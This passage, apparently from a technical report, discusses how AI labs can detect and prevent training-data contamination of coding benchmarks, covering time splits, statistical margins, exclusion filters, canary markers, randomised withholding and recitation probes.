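Public benchmarks use simpler rules. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), which tests how well models review code, recommends using only pull requests merged after each tested model's training cutoff. This can let some answers into the training data, because the answers are comments that reviewers write before the merge. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025), which draws new bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects, flags a result if the bug report is older than the model's release. This rule is safer because a report usually comes before its fix and training data ends before release. Inside a company, the report date is less reliable because engineers sometimes open a ticket when they already have the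 fix.

Outsiders also have trouble determining training cutoffs. Developers often publish one date for a model that went through several stages of training, or none at all. For models without a published date, *BenchChecker* assumed a cutoff three months before release. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, infers training timelines by asking models questions about dates, but warns that all the results are estimates. A lab can check the dates of its own data in its records, so it has little excuse for relying on a single published cutoff.

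### Changes without a single clear date

Suppose the team reverts the data-loader fix on 22 March and merges it again on 5 May. A program that collects recent merges would date the task to 5 May, after the logs end, but the solution has existed since 10 March. Checking the latest code before the cutoff would not reveal the problem, because the fix had been removed by then. *BenchChecker* had the same problem with public code. It looks for a fix in the last snapshot before the cutoff. Of the exposed fixes that this check missed, 87% had been in earlier training snapshots but were no longer visible in the last one. Older releases, forks and past revisions had preserved them.

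Fixes that engineers copy between branches cause a similar error. A team might fix a bug on the main branch in March and apply the same change to an older release in June, which creates a new commit with a new date. Git can compute a fingerprint of a change that ignores its date and line numbers, so a lab can find exact copies automatically. If the engineer adapted the fix to the older code, the fingerprints will differ and someone has to compare the two changes.

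Tasks from long projects are harder to date because their solutions appear gradually. A design document in January may settle the main idea, and the code may follow in 20 pull requests over the next six months. If the document reveals how to do the work, the January date applies to every task that depends on it. A bug in the same project that engineers first noticed in June can still have a later date.

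Using only projects that were both designed and merged after the training data end makes the clean set unrepresentative. If the data end on 30 April and the lab runs the test on 31 July, no project that took more than about three months from first design to merge can qualify. The remaining tasks are shorter than the lab's usual work, and the longest projects, which are excluded, probably reveal the most about research ability.

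Some models have no final cutoff because the lab keeps updating them. Each version needs its own list of clean tasks, since a task that is clean for the April version may not be for the May version. The lab can freeze one version and collect tasks until it has enough. It can also have the current version attempt each bug as soon as the report arrives, save the attempt, and grade it after the engineers merge their own fix. The attempt predates the engineers' fix, so the model can't have trained on that fix. However, the lab has to hide the attempt from those engineers, and it loses the task if nobody fixes the bug.

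### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

A time split gives the lab a cleaner score, but it doesn't measure how much contamination had raised the old one. To estimate that, the lab can test the same model on tasks from before and after the cutoff. A sharp drop in the score at the cutoff suggests that the model remembered some of the older solutions.

When a model has several cutoffs, the date of the drop can also suggest which data source caused the contamination. In the data-loader case, a drop for tasks that first appeared after 15 March would point to the repository snapshot, and a drop for those that first appeared after 30 April would point to the agent logs.

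The best-known early example comes from *LiveCodeBench* (2024), which collects programming-contest problems and their release dates. A base model from DeepSeek passed about 60% of the problems that the contest site LeetCode released in May 2023, and almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's score fell for problems released from November 2023, the official cutoff for its training data. The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on problems from other sites stayed fairly smooth across release dates.

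DeepSeek's developers had seen a similar pattern when they tested models for *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) on 180 recent LeetCode problems, collected to avoid contamination. Their models and GPT-4-Turbo still did better on the July and August contests than on later ones, and the developers warned other researchers about possible contamination. But *LiveCodeBench* gives GPT-4-Turbo's cutoff as April 2023, before any of those contests. Either GPT-4-Turbo was trained on later data than its cutoff suggests, or the summer problems were easier.

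Comparing programming languages can help separate these explanations. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), a study of functional programming, GPT-4o passed 52.0% of the Java tasks from before its cutoff but 32.8% of the later ones, and its score in Scala fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data, its scores stayed low and stable. If the later problems were harder, those scores should have fallen too, unless they were already too low to fall much.

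Tests based on real repositories have produced less clear results. Badertdinov and colleagues compared model scores on tasks from January 2025 with those on tasks from March and April. Of 13 model configurations, only GPT-4.1 scored noticeably lower on the later tasks, dropping from 31.1% to 26.7%. OpenAI gives June 2024 as that model's knowledge cutoff. Both sets of tasks were therefore probably newer than most of its training data, so contamination is unlikely to explain the drop.

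*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 1,319 tasks. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a fairly stable pass rate on tasks dated from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The model came out in February 2025, so its training cutoff almost certainly fell within that period. The pass rate dipped slightly in the last quarter of 2024 but recovered in the next, which is not what contamination would produce.

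The same agent and model solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified and only 19.25% of the new tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may have overfitted to the older benchmark. Unfamiliar projects don't fully explain the gap, because the agent solved only 22.96% of the new tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses. But people had vetted the older tasks by hand, while an automatic pipeline built the new ones. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that such pipelines can produce tasks that nobody could solve from the bug report alone. Comparing tasks within one benchmark avoids most of this problem.

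### How changing difficulty can imitate or hide a drop

A before-and-after comparison assumes that the two groups of tasks are equally hard. In a lab's own repository, they often aren't, for example because agents take over the easier work and leave people with harder changes.

Broken tasks can cause a drop in scores that looks like evidence of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Suppose a model has seen none of the solutions, and it solves 80% of working tasks and no broken ones. If 10% of the tasks from before the training cutoff and 30% of those from after it are broken, the model's score falls from 72% to 56% at the cutoff.

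Easier tasks in the newer set can hide the drop in score that would reveal contamination. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the agent solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but fewer than 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files or more than 100 lines. If an agent solves 48% of a lab's small tasks and 10% of its large ones without contamination, it scores 29% on an older set with equal numbers of both and about 40% on a newer set where 80% of the tasks are small. Contamination could then raise the older score by 11 points, and the comparison would show no difference. A time split makes this error more likely because it removes long projects from the newer set.

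Rewriting the tasks can also remove a drop. *Test of Time* (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite LiveCodeBench problems without changing the underlying solutions, and the drop after the cutoff was no longer clear for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A plausible explanation is that the models recognised the original wording. A lab that has a model turn old tickets into test prompts may therefore find no drop even if the tickets and their fixes were in the training data, so it should also run the comparison with the original tickets.

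A lab could correct for difficulty by pairing each newer task with a similar older one. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) studies 51,000 tasks and looks for the causes of difficulty in the required patch, the repository and the bug report. The lab could match tasks on all three, for example by the number of files changed, the part of the codebase and the detail of the report. Matching will not remove differences that nobody recorded.

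Another way is to use a second model as a control. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) does this with LiveCodeBench, where later contests are harder. It compares models such as GPT-4o, whose cutoff falls in the middle of the period, with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose cutoff is later than the last problem. The control models have no cutoff of their own within the period, so a change in their scores should reflect only the changing problems. The calculation is

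estimated effect = (B_tested − A_tested) − (B_control − A_control),

where B is the pass rate on tasks before the tested model's cutoff and A is the pass rate on tasks after it. If the tested model falls from 70% to 52% and the control falls from 62% to 54%, the estimate is 18 − 8 = 10 points.

For private code, the best control is another company's model that has never had access to the repository. The method still assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points. A much stronger control might solve the harder tasks almost as easily as the others, and the calculation would count a drop caused by difficulty as contamination.

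### How many tasks a comparison needs

Even with perfectly matched difficulty, chance will produce some difference between the two groups. If a model has a pass rate p on both, and each group has n tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

With a pass rate of 60% and 100 tasks on each side of the cutoff, the 95% margin of error on the difference in pass rates is 1.96 × √(0.48/100) = 0.136, or about 14 percentage points. A drop from 65% to 55% would therefore be compatible with both no contamination and an effect of more than 20 points.

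| Tasks on each side | Margin on the difference, at pass rates near 60% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30 points |
| 50 | 19 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 740 | 5 points |

OpenAI's debugging evaluation has 41 bugs, so splitting them at a training cutoff would leave about 20 on each side. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 30 percentage points, so the comparison could detect only a very large effect.

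Realistic amounts of contamination are easy to miss even with 100 tasks on each side. A model that has seen a fifth of the older tasks, as in the earlier example, might score 63% on tasks from before the cutoff and 55% on tasks from after it. An eight-point difference matters for a decision near a safety threshold, but a comparison of this size would find it statistically significant only about one time in five. A lab that finds no significant drop should therefore report the margin rather than conclude that the test was clean.

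Running each task several times reduces the luck involved in a single attempt, but it doesn't change which tasks happened to fall on each side of the cutoff. Badertdinov and colleagues ran every model five times and gave GPT-4.1 standard errors of about one point. Those errors cover only the variation between runs, so they make the model's drop of 4.4 points look more convincing than it is. The reported percentages imply 117 tasks from January and 105 from March and April, and differences between the tasks alone could produce a margin of up to about 12 points.

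Comparing two models on the same tasks is easier because both face the same difficulty, but 100 tasks can still be too few. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) tested seven models five times each on 100 tasks that engineers had written for unfamiliar codebases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Adding a control model can widen the margin further. If the two models' successes are unrelated, the margin for 100 tasks on each side rises from 14 to about 19 points. It falls below 14 only if the correlation between their successes is above 0.5, meaning that they mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks.

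*BenchChecker* shows that a large effect can rest on few tasks. It removed the SWE-bench Verified tasks whose fixes were probably in a model's training data and recalculated the leaderboard scores. On tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, the scores of all ten leading submissions fell by at least 20% in relative terms. The top submission went from 19 of 42 tasks (45%) to 9 of 25 (36%), so it had solved 10 of the 17 removed tasks (59%). The 23-point difference between its success rates on the removed and remaining tasks has a margin of error of about 30 points.

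The agreement between the ten submissions is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all attempted the same tasks and seven used Claude 4 models. Across all difficulty levels, the relative drop on this benchmark shrank from 42.5% for a model from 2023 to 5.2% for one from 2025, although the other nine leading submissions still dropped by 7% to 12%. Newer models may depend less on memory, or they may be good enough to solve most of the tasks whether or not they remember them.

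### Why a clean set expires

A task created after one model's training data ends may predate the end of the next model's training data. This happened to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, before it could publish its results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents try to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

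Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the starting method. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their training data probably included the paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method from a partial version of SDPO, without mentioning the source. It got the highest score of any model, which Owen and Bye attribute mostly to memorisation. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

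Without those signs, Astra's score would have looked like a jump in the ability to invent new methods. The test still measured how well a model could make the method work, which was hard even for a model that knew it, but it no longer measured invention, as Epoch AI had intended. To test later models on invention, Epoch AI would need a newer discovery. Similarly, whenever a lab trains a new model on more recent data, it needs newer code changes to test that model.

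Publishing a test can shorten its useful life, because copies of the questions and answers spread across the web. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found base models that reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. To limit such leaks, Pigott released only 24 of the 100 *ExpertCrowd-SWE* tasks.

Public projects deal with expiry by adding new tasks. According to Harbor, a platform for running tests of AI agents, the SWE-rebench leaderboard set has grown to 860 Python tasks and gets a new batch every month. A new model's score should include only the batches dated after its cutoffs. A lab can still compare the new model fairly with an older one by running both on the newest set, as long as nobody has updated the older model since. It should not compare the new model's score with the older model's score on last year's tasks.

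A single lab may not produce suitable tasks fast enough. If 25 changes a month have clear descriptions and reliable tests, and the lab tests its model two months after the last cutoff, it has 50 clean tasks. At a pass rate of 60%, the margin of error on its score is 14 points. Getting 100 tasks would take another two months, by which time the lab may have finished training the next model on newer logs. A lab that cannot wait that long has to exclude older changes, and every record of them, from training so that it can still use them as tasks.

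## Keeping repositories out of training and checking that they stayed out

An exclusion list names the repositories, files, changes or logs that a lab must leave out of its training data. With a complete list, the lab could test a new model on a fix its engineers merged two years ago. Completing the list is hard because engineers and agents copy code, edit it and write about it, and the list covers only the copies somebody knew about.

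### What gets past each level of exclusion

A lab can exclude a whole repository, one folder, a single change or individual agent logs. The table applies each choice to the hypothetical data-loader fix.

| Level | What the lab leaves out | How the fix can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | All files and their history | Copies in other repositories, agent logs, chat and documents |
| Folder | The data-loading code and its history | Tests and documentation in other folders, or a file that someone moved |
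| Single change | The pull request, its branch and its review comments | Any copy of the data loader from after the fix |
| Agent log | Sessions that opened or discussed the repaired code | The repository itself, or practice problems from a model that trained on the log |

Excluding the whole repository is the easiest rule to enforce, but a lab with a monorepo would lose most of its own code. Excluding single changes loses the least code but is the hardest to do properly. If the lab drops the pull request but trains on a snapshot from April, the repaired file is still in the training data. The lab could use a snapshot from before the first draft on 10 March or remove the data loader from later snapshots. It could also undo the fix in the training copy, but this becomes difficult once other changes build on the repaired lines, and it trains the model on a bug the team has already fixed.

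The exclusion list also reveals the test tasks to the training team. One remedy is to exclude ten times as many changes as the lab plans to use in tests. The training team then can't tell which changes are test tasks, and the testers have spare tasks for later models.

### Repository names and file hashes

The simplest filter drops everything from a named repository. This misses code copied into other repositories, so Zhu and colleagues also checked the content of their public pull requests.

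Zhu and colleagues' first content check uses SHA-256, a function that turns a file into a short fingerprint. Identical files have the same fingerprint, and changing one character produces a different one. They flagged any training example containing a file whose fingerprint matched that of any version of a file in the test repositories over the whole test period. This catches an exact copy in any repository, under any name, but misses a copy with a new licence notice at the top.

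For its own tests, a lab would need a list of fingerprints for every version of the data loader since the first draft, including those on branches. It may want to leave the older versions off the list, since the model would gain only familiarity with the code from them.

### Overlapping text

To catch partial copies, Zhu and colleagues also excluded any example that shared a sequence of 15 tokens with the code of a reference change. *daVinci-Dev* measured overlap as a proportion when it checked its training data against HumanEval, a set of short programming problems:

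leakage ratio = (13-token sequences that the test item shares with a training document) / (all 13-token sequences in the test item)

Each distinct sequence counts once, and the item's score is its highest ratio with any single training document. After reading some of the closest matches, the researchers set the threshold at 0.10 and removed 24 HumanEval problems from the test.

Suppose the data-loader patch is 60 tokens long. It has 60 − 13 + 1 = 48 13-token sequences, assuming that none repeats. A document that contains the first 40 tokens of the patch has 40 − 13 + 1 = 28 of them, a ratio of 28/48 = 0.58. If someone copies the whole patch but changes every thirteenth token, every 13-token sequence in the copy includes a changed token and the ratio falls to 0, although only four of the 60 tokens are different.

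| Training document | Shared 13-token sequences | Leakage ratio | Shares a 15-token sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole patch | 48 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Its first 40 tokens | 28 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Its first 16 tokens | 4 | 0.08 | Yes |
| The whole patch with every thirteenth token changed | 0 | 0 | No |
| A chat message that explains the fix in words | 0 | 0 | No |

Renaming a variable that occurs every few lines can have the same effect as changing every thirteenth token, and the model may still learn from the altered copy. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100-token passages in the fine-tuning data of a small model and measured how well they could tell these passages from unseen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.59 with a single copy of a passage and 0.90 with ten exact copies. When one copy was exact and the other nine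 each had four tokens replaced, it was 0.87. The altered copies therefore strengthened the model's memory almost as much as exact ones.

Stricter filters reduce word-for-word recall. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it could complete from the first. They then removed those passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. After they removed only exact copies, the new model still completed about 40% of the passages. Removing partial matches as well reduced this to about 1%. Some of the remaining completions came from near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others from patterns that a model can continue without having seen the passage, such as counting. The experiment did not test whether a model could express the same content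 in other words, which is enough to pass a hidden test.

Strict filters also flag harmless text. In *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise*, Chesnokov and Mingazov (2026) checked a code-search test for 13-token overlaps with their training data and flagged 22.83% of one part of the test. Much of the overlap was standard code common to many programs, or short questions such as "Copy an array". Removing every flagged item changed their model's score only from 0.5992 to 0.6011. A lab can reduce false alarms by giving rare sequences more weight, as *IronLLM* (2026) does when searching small language models' training data for test questions.

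The ratio also depends on the reference text. *daVinci-Dev* joined each problem to its solution before counting, which works for HumanEval because both are short. If a lab joined a 540-token bug report to its 60-token patch, the combined text would have 588 sequences. A document containing the entire patch but none of the report would share 48 of them, a ratio of 0.08, and would pass the filter. The lab should therefore calculate a separate ratio for the patch.

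### Similar descriptions

Zhu and colleagues also compared bug reports, excluding an example if the Jaccard similarity between its text and a test task's report was above 0.5. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct elements two texts share, divided by the number of distinct elements across both. For example, if the elements are words, and two reports with 20 and 22 distinct words share 15 of them, the similarity is 15 / (20 + 22 − 15) = 0.56, so the filter removes the example.

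This works for a copied or lightly edited ticket. It fails if one engineer writes "restarted runs repeat some examples" and another writes "duplicate batches after resuming a job", because the two descriptions have no words in common. An embedding search could match them, but it also returns many unrelated data loader bugs. *IronLLM* therefore counts a match as contamination only if the training example also has the same evaluation target as the test question. For a code change, the lab would have to check whether the matching text reveals the fix, which usually requires a person or a model to read it.

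After filtering, Zhu and colleagues used embeddings to look for remaining leaks. They sorted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by similarity to the closest training example and divided them into five equal groups. If leaked solutions had helped the model, it should have done best on the most similar tasks. Instead, it solved 25% of those and 31% of the least similar ones. This is reassuring, but the groups may have differed in difficulty, and a few leaked solutions would hardly change the solve rate for a group of 100 tasks.

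### Marker strings planted in files

A lab can also put a marker, a string that occurs nowhere else, in every file it wants to exclude. The training pipeline then drops any document that contains the marker, even if someone has moved or renamed the file. But a marker at the top of a file does not appear in a diff of later lines, or in the log of an agent that read only lines 200 to 260. Markers in every function would catch more of these fragments, but agents might copy them into unrelated code, which the filter would then exclude too.

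Markers can also show after training that excluded material got into the training data. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, has a 28-character marker in its public repository and in every item of its private test set. The maintainers search a model's answers for exact copies of the marker and for near-copies with a wrong character or a missing piece. A model that reproduces the marker may have trained on the public repository. If the model's developers never had access to that repository, the marker suggests that the private set leaked.

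A lab could plant one marker in its repository, another in its agent logs and a third in its chat archive. If the model reproduces one, the lab can tell which source leaked. These markers must differ from the ones the filter looks for. Otherwise the filter removes every marked document, and the model can train on unmarked copies without anyone noticing.

A model that cannot reproduce a marker may still have trained on the file. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found that models memorised markers made of rare tokens more easily than random-token markers. Planting a rare-token marker 16 times instead of once doubled their measure of its leakage. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) warns that recovering a marker is weak evidence of whether a model remembers other training records, and that adding more markers can greatly increase unintended memorisation.

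### Searching the training data for one change

The most direct check is to search the finished training data for the reference change. The developer can do this because it has both the data and the change. Outsiders cannot if the developer keeps the data private, so they have to rely on the model's behaviour.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of this kind for public test questions. The developers built an index of eight-token sequences from the test items and looked for them in every training document. When they found one, they extended the match token by token and scored the total overlap. They removed the whole document if it scored 0.85 or more. They also recorded the file and line of each match and logged every line they removed.

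They found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, most of them near-exact copies. Four datasets supplied about two-thirds of the removed documents, and one of the four consisted of synthetic texts about data science written by other models. A lab should therefore search its synthetic data as well as the original code.

The developers note that their search does not find paraphrased or translated test items. It found only 24 documents that matched MBPP+, a version of the MBPP exercises, whereas the meaning-based search of Olmo 3's data found near-duplicates of every MBPP problem. The two projects searched different data, but the gap is so large that a text search probably misses most near-duplicates.

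To search for the data-loader fix, the lab could proceed as follows:

1. Collect every version of the fix, along with its description, review comments and distinctive names such as "resume_cursor".
2. Search every dataset from every training stage for exact text, including the data of any earlier model whose weights the lab started from.
3. Run an embedding search for explanations and rewritten code, and have a person or a model read the closest matches.
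4. Record where each match occurred, which stage used it and how many times the model trained on it.

The lab has to search all the data, because a sample is likely to miss a single fix. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a study of how to select training data, removed overlaps with its test questions, then checked samples of a million documents and found no remaining matches. That was enough for a study of average scores. But even if a random million documents contain no matches, the full collection could still have about three per million, or 3,000 in a billion, and the data-loader fix might appear in only five documents.

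The lab can run this search months later only if it has kept the list of datasets, the final data or a searchable index of it, the number of passes over each part, the version of the exclusion list it used, and the settings of every filter. If it finds a match after training, it can drop the task from the test, but removing the text from the training data helps only future models, as in Cursor's case. A log of removed lines also contains the answers, so it belongs on the exclusion list.

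The lab can also test its filters before training. It could add 20 exact copies of a fix to a trial dataset, along with 20 copies that use different variable names and 20 explanations of the fix in words. If the filters catch all 20 exact copies, 12 of the renamed copies and 3 of the explanations, the lab knows that exclusion works for exact copies and mostly fails for explanations.

### What exclusion costs

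A lab that keeps all its code out of training may get a model less useful to its staff. The lab would give up some of the benefit Google's engineers got from their customised model.

Pull requests from other repositories were enough to improve the model that Zhu and colleagues trained, so much of the general skill does not depend on the tested repository. A lab could therefore exclude a few thousand changes and probably lose little, as long as it keeps the rest.

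Training on old snapshots probably has bigger drawbacks. If the lab wants to test on changes from the past year and cannot cleanly remove them from later snapshots, its newest usable snapshot is a year old. The model then learns outdated names and tools, although it can still read the current code while it works. The lab could train a second version on recent code for its staff, but then it would be testing a different model from the one its staff use.

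### Withholding a random slice of changes

As a compromise, the lab can train on most of its changes and withhold a random selection. It first lists all the changes that would make good test tasks, then draws lots to decide which half to exclude, along with their logs and discussions. After training, it tests the model on both halves:

effect of exposure = pass rate on included changes − pass rate on withheld changes

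Random selection makes the two halves equally difficult on average. Size, age, clarity of the bug report and every other property, recorded or not, can differ between them only by chance. The pass rate on the withheld half also gives the lab an uncontaminated score.

Choosing the groups in any other way loses this protection. *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small language models, compares scores on test questions that overlap heavily with the training data and on those that overlap little. For the larger model, the difference was significant on one benchmark when the researchers searched for shared 13-token sequences, but not 20-token ones. Even that difference could have another cause, since questions that appear widely on the web may be easier.

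Random withholding can also use far more tasks than a time split, because it is not limited to recent changes. At 25 suitable changes a month, five years of history contain 1,500. With 750 in each half and pass rates near 60%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about five percentage points, so a gap between 63% and 55% would be statistically significant. The most laborious part is writing hidden tests for all 1,500 changes.

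### How later snapshots and shared code spoil the comparison

The calculation assumes that the model has not seen the withheld fixes. If it has seen some of them in later snapshots, the measured effect is too small. Suppose the model passes 75% of tasks whose fix it has seen and 55% of the others, so the true effect is 20 points. If later snapshots contain 40% of the withheld fixes, the pass rate on the withheld half is 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 75 = 63%. The lab would measure an effect of 12 points and report a "clean" score that is eight points too high.

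If the lab drops the leaked tasks from the withheld half, the two halves will no longer be comparable, because fixes in widely copied files are more likely to leak and may also be easier or harder than others. The lab should report the original comparison alongside any corrected one.

Shared code causes a different problem. If the lab withholds the data-loader fix but trains on a fix for the same fault in the evaluation loader, the model has a near-duplicate of the answer. To prevent this, the lab can group related changes and draw lots for whole groups. This makes the comparison less precise, because tasks in one group tend to succeed or fail together. The variance of the difference grows by a factor of

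1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and the five-point margin grows to about seven.

Grouping does not remove more general spillover, such as learning how the lab words its tasks. To measure that, the lab needs a comparison model trained on neither half. Training a second full-size model would be very expensive, so the lab would probably use two small ones that differ only in whether they trained on the included changes. The table gives hypothetical results.

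| Small model | Pass rate on included half | Pass rate on withheld half |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on neither half | 40% | 40% |
| Trained on the included half | 58% | 46% |

The second model's pass rates on the two halves differ by 12 points, but training on the included half raised the pass rate on that half by 18 points over the first model's, and on the other half by six. Those six points could come from familiarity with the code or from fixes in one half that reveal fixes in the other. Training only on older snapshots would show how much familiarity contributes.

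### Experiments with random exposure

No AI lab appears to have published such an experiment on its own code changes, but researchers have done it with public test questions. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Hubble*, where they trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly assigned each test question to appear in the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and trained matching models without any of the inserted text. They also removed 7,540 documents that already matched the text they planned to insert, so that questions assigned a count of zero would be absent from the training data.

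For the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the test sets. Accuracy on the withheld questions mostly did not improve, and it fell on one test set. In pretraining, the difference in accuracy between included and withheld questions may therefore be a fairly good measure of exposure. Spillover was much greater on the murder mysteries in the near-duplicate experiments with Olmo 3, but those experiments used fine-tuning and many related examples.

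Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorized text after fewer copies, so a small comparison model may underestimate the effect. But their models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion, so using a small training set may overestimate it. They found that a model trained on the inserted text only in the first quarter of training no longer showed memorization at the end, while one trained on it in the last quarter showed more than usual. A lab should therefore add its changes to the small model's training at the same stage as in the real one.

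Bordt and Pawelczyk avoided some of the extra computation by running ten experiments in a single training run. They altered only 1.8% of the data and found little effect on the model's general performance. One experiment added test questions with their answers to the training data. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on questions that appeared four times and by 19 points on those that appeared 144 times. To check whether the experiments had affected each other, they continued training from a saved checkpoint and found negligible interactions. A lab could similarly withhold a random half of a set of changes from its main training run and measure the effect on the model it actually uses. But with 750 changes in each half, it could not detect an effect as small as one point.

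Exposure late in training can matter much more. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One was trained on clean examples, and the other on a mixture that included six complete benchmarks, each repeated three times. The contaminated copy scored 53.27% on average, against 42.47% for the clean one. It was also trained on 5,000 fewer clean examples, so contamination was not the only difference between them. The researchers could have compared exposed and unexposed questions within the same model by training on a random half of each benchmark.

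## Testing whether a model has seen the reference change

A search of the training data depends on the lab's records being complete and accurate, and a text search misses fixes that someone described in other words. Testers can also examine the finished model for signs that it has seen a particular fix. Some of these tests need only the model's written answers. Others need the probability the model gives to each token, and a few need the model's internal state or an earlier version of the model.

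Any such test can flag a fix the model never saw (a false positive) or miss one it did see (a false negative). False positives are a particular problem on internal code because a team's conventions make the right patch predictable. If every other program in the lab's repository saves its position the same way before a restart, a model that knows those programs can write the data-loader fix without having seen it.

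### Asking the model to recite the fix

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit published in February. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks, from Django, require a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

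OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, so the model may have passed without seeing the patch. Inside a lab, a weekly summary of merged changes could have the same effect.

To find out how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the reference change and the tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had memorized, and it could vary its questions, the model's instructions and the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the reference change, its questions could have given the answer away, so another judge model checked the most serious cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

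Gemini 3 Flash provided the clearest evidence. Given only a task's ID, it reproduced details of the description and the code change itself that no model could work out from the ID, including a corrected pattern for valid usernames and the exact line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of a description, which said that Django's login code should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the right class and method and wrote the new condition, which stops the login if either the username or the password is missing. The excerpt reveals the username check but not the password check. OpenAI calls this the exact reference change, but GPT-5.2 put the condition before the code that looks for a custom username field, and the real fix puts it after. GPT-5.2's version would reject a login that supplies the username only under a custom field name. The model seems to have memorized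 the condition without its correct position.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it from Astropy, an astronomy library. OpenAI counts this as strong contamination, but those lines were in the repository until the fix deleted them. GPT-5's question had also revealed which behaviour the fix removed. A model that had seen only the old code could have given the same answer, so this is better evidence that the model knew the old code than that it had seen the fix.

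OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recite, so nobody can use the audit to correct a score. When OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete patch word for word.

A lab could question a model about the lab's own code changes in the same way. Suppose it tells the model that restarted runs repeat some examples, and the model names the data loader and the function that saves progress. This could be a false positive, because both were in the old code and the model could name them without having seen the fix. The test would give a false negative if the model had seen the fix but had learned not to recite code, or remembered the fix only when it had the old file to work on. The lab can estimate the false positive rate by asking the same questions about changes newer than all the training data. If the model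 appears to recite 5% of those, the lab should expect about the same rate among older changes the model never saw.

### Asking where the bug is

A model that cannot see a program's code should often be unable to tell which file contains a bug. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bug reports, either alone or with a list of the repository's file paths, and asked which files the fix would change.

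They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and three sets for comparison. One was 500 bug reports from five other popular Python projects, taken from the BeetleBox collection. The other two were SWE-rebench tasks from January and September 2025, both after November 2024, which they give as the models' knowledge cutoff. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar.

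| Tasks | Report only, all files right | Report only, at least one right | Report and paths, all files right | Report and paths, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 74.0% |

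Given only the bug report, the model named every changed file for 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 12% to 17% in the other sets. Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark was probably in the training data. They also cite an earlier study in which OpenAI's o3 identified the buggy file for 76% of SWE-bench tasks from the description alone, while models scored below 53% on repositories outside the benchmark.

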